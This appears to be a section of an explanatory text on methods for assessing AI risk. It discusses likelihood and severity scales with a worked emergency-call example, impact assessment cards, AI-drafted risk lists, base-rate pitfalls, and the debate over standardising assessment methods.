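The assessor starts by listing the system's features in four groups: what it can do, what it knows, what it can access, and which parts of society it could affect. For each feature, the assessor considers how it could lead to harm, both when the AI performs a harmful task well and when it fails at a useful one. The assessor then writes out the chain of events, estimates each step and combines the estimates.

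The fake-call attack makes a short chain. With invented figures for one year:

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to flood the queue | 0.5 | Judgement, from attacks on other control rooms |
| The calls fill the queue, given an attempt | 0.6 | 30 of 50 test attacks succeeded |
| An urgent patient waits too long, given a full queue | 0.5 | Number of urgent calls in a typical hour |
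| All three | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 | |

A probability of 0.15 means odds of about 1 to 6. Wisakanto and colleagues use nine likelihood levels, from odds longer than 1 to a trillion up to odds between 1 to 10 and 1 to 1, so this risk belongs in the top level. A second assessor who thinks the chance of an attempt is only 0.1 would get an overall probability of 0.03, or odds of about 1 to 32, and choose a lower level. The two assessors could see at once that they disagree about the attackers and not about the software.

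Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with examples for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. This range suits a model that millions of people use, but it leaves few levels for rating harms in a control room, where the difference between one death and five matters.

The assessor must also record the assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong. In a team, each member first makes an independent estimate. If the estimates are far apart, the members compare their reasons and may revise their estimates, but they do not have to agree fully. The team then keeps the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk.

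That last rule is cautious, but it makes results depend on the size of the team. Ten assessors are more likely than two to include someone with a very high estimate. A regulator comparing two systems could conclude that one is more dangerous only because more people assessed it.

The spreadsheet also converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, so the final step is still a matrix. Its likelihood bands differ by orders of magnitude, which suits rare events much better than three equal bands. Risks near a boundary could still be ranked in the wrong order, but the written estimates behind each level make such a mistake easier to find.

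Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the method and liked the breakdown into steps. They also recommended practice exercises for assessors, like the two examples that raters worked through in *Beyond the Mandate*. But Wisakanto and colleagues report no experiment in which separate teams assessed the same AI system, so the claim that standard scales make assessments more consistent is plausible but unproven. The spreadsheet was an early version still in its first user tests. They concede that the estimates may not be "perfectly reproducible" and that the work takes considerable time and expertise.

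### Impact cards and AI-drafted risk lists

Other researchers have focused on whether people can use a finished assessment. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a short summary that gives a system's purpose, its risk level under the AI Act, its benefits, its risks with the mitigation for each, and where to report a problem. Twelve people in three focus groups helped design it.

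The researchers then tested the card on 235 people, who were AI developers, compliance experts or members of the American public. Each participant received either the card or a full impact assessment report and wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. In all three groups, people with the card finished sooner and wrote better emails.

The experiment is good evidence for giving the official who signs the risk acceptance a short summary on top of the file. It compared a card with a report, so it provides no evidence about whether the ratings are accurate or whether two teams would write the same card about the same system. A clear card could also make a wrong rating more persuasive, and a busy official might never open the full report.

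AI can help with an earlier stage, listing the risks. For *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 *model cards*, the descriptions developers publish with their AI models. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had risk sections identical to ones in a set of 2,672 cards. They built a tool that searches this set and 649 real incidents for relevant material, then drafts a list of risks and mitigations for a particular model and its uses.

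In one study, 50 developers had to argue for adopting an AI model for hiring, and 74% preferred the drafted report to an ordinary model card. In a second study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for a media task. The drafted reports led them to give better reasons and choose more cautiously.

These studies tested how useful the reports were to readers choosing a model, not whether a drafted list would include the hazards that later caused harm in a particular workplace. A tool that learns from published cards and incidents might well list speech recognition's difficulty with accents, but its sources would not include local facts such as the district having only two ambulances.

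Assessors can also agree for the wrong reason. If forty control rooms draft their hazard lists with the same tool, the lists will look alike, and an auditor might take this as a sign of quality. A hazard missing from the tool's sources would be missing from all forty lists. It would be safer for each team to write its own list first and then use the tool to look for gaps.

### Whether everyone should use one method

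People who want a standard method can point to the ammonia plant, where two teams used the same basic rate for mechanical failures but produced estimates that differed by a factor of 20,000. This was largely because they assumed different hours of use and counted different causes of damage. Settling such questions in advance takes almost no effort and loses no local knowledge. An agency that buys software for forty control rooms could also reuse most of one assessment and concentrate on the local differences. Wisakanto and colleagues add that standard records would let regulators compare different systems, or successive versions of the same one.

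Opponents of numerical ratings worry about false precision, because a score of 54% or odds of 1 to 6 looks like a measurement even if half of it is guesswork. Canada's formula produces an exact percentage for every system, even when assessors answered "don't know" to several questions. Broad bands reduce this problem, though readers may still treat a band as more certain than it is.

The loss of context is a more serious objection. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026) that methods built for conditions in richer countries miss important problems elsewhere. One of their examples is a system that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risks to their welfare. Their organisation's audit found that the system in practice detected poverty, and that it often scored children unlike any in its training data.

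They also found performance claims that no longer held once auditors considered how common the predicted problem was. Suppose a system detects 95% of children at risk and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half of 10,000 children are at risk, it flags 4,750 correctly and 250 wrongly. If only 1% are at risk, it flags 95 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about five out of six flags are mistakes. A standard form with one box for accuracy would show 95% in both cases.

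But this is as much a reason to design a better form as to have none. A standard could require each assessor to find and report the number of wrong flags per hundred in the local population. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves regret that funders' conditions sometimes kept them from applying a consistent method. They want assessments that fit the place and can also be compared.

A common rule can settle some disagreements, such as those over hours of use, the period a probability covers and the evidence needed to count a safeguard. Any reasonable rule on these matters is better than none. Such a rule cannot resolve the mental health experts' dispute, because they disagree about what a good answer is. A standard that forced them to agree would hide the most important information in their ratings. Assessors can instead record both views and leave the choice to the official who accepts the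 risk.

A fixed core with supplements for each sector would be a reasonable compromise. Every assessor would use the same core definitions and likelihood bands, while specialists in health, energy or transport would supply typical hazards and examples of each severity level. NIST's planned overlays for AI security take a similar approach.

The supplements could bring back the original problem, however. If the health supplement calls one death "major" and the water supplement uses that word only for a town without water for a week, a minister still can't compare the ratings for a hospital and a reservoir. Emergency-call software belongs to both health and communications, and its provider would prefer the more lenient supplement. Sector committees may also know little about a particular district, so a supplement would still need to allow for local facts such as the two ambulances and the local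 accent.

Governments could test how much a common core helps before making it compulsory. Several teams could assess the same real AI system with the draft method, as the seven teams did with the ammonia plant, and compare their lists, ratings and decisions. It is unclear whether any government has tried this with an AI impact assessment.
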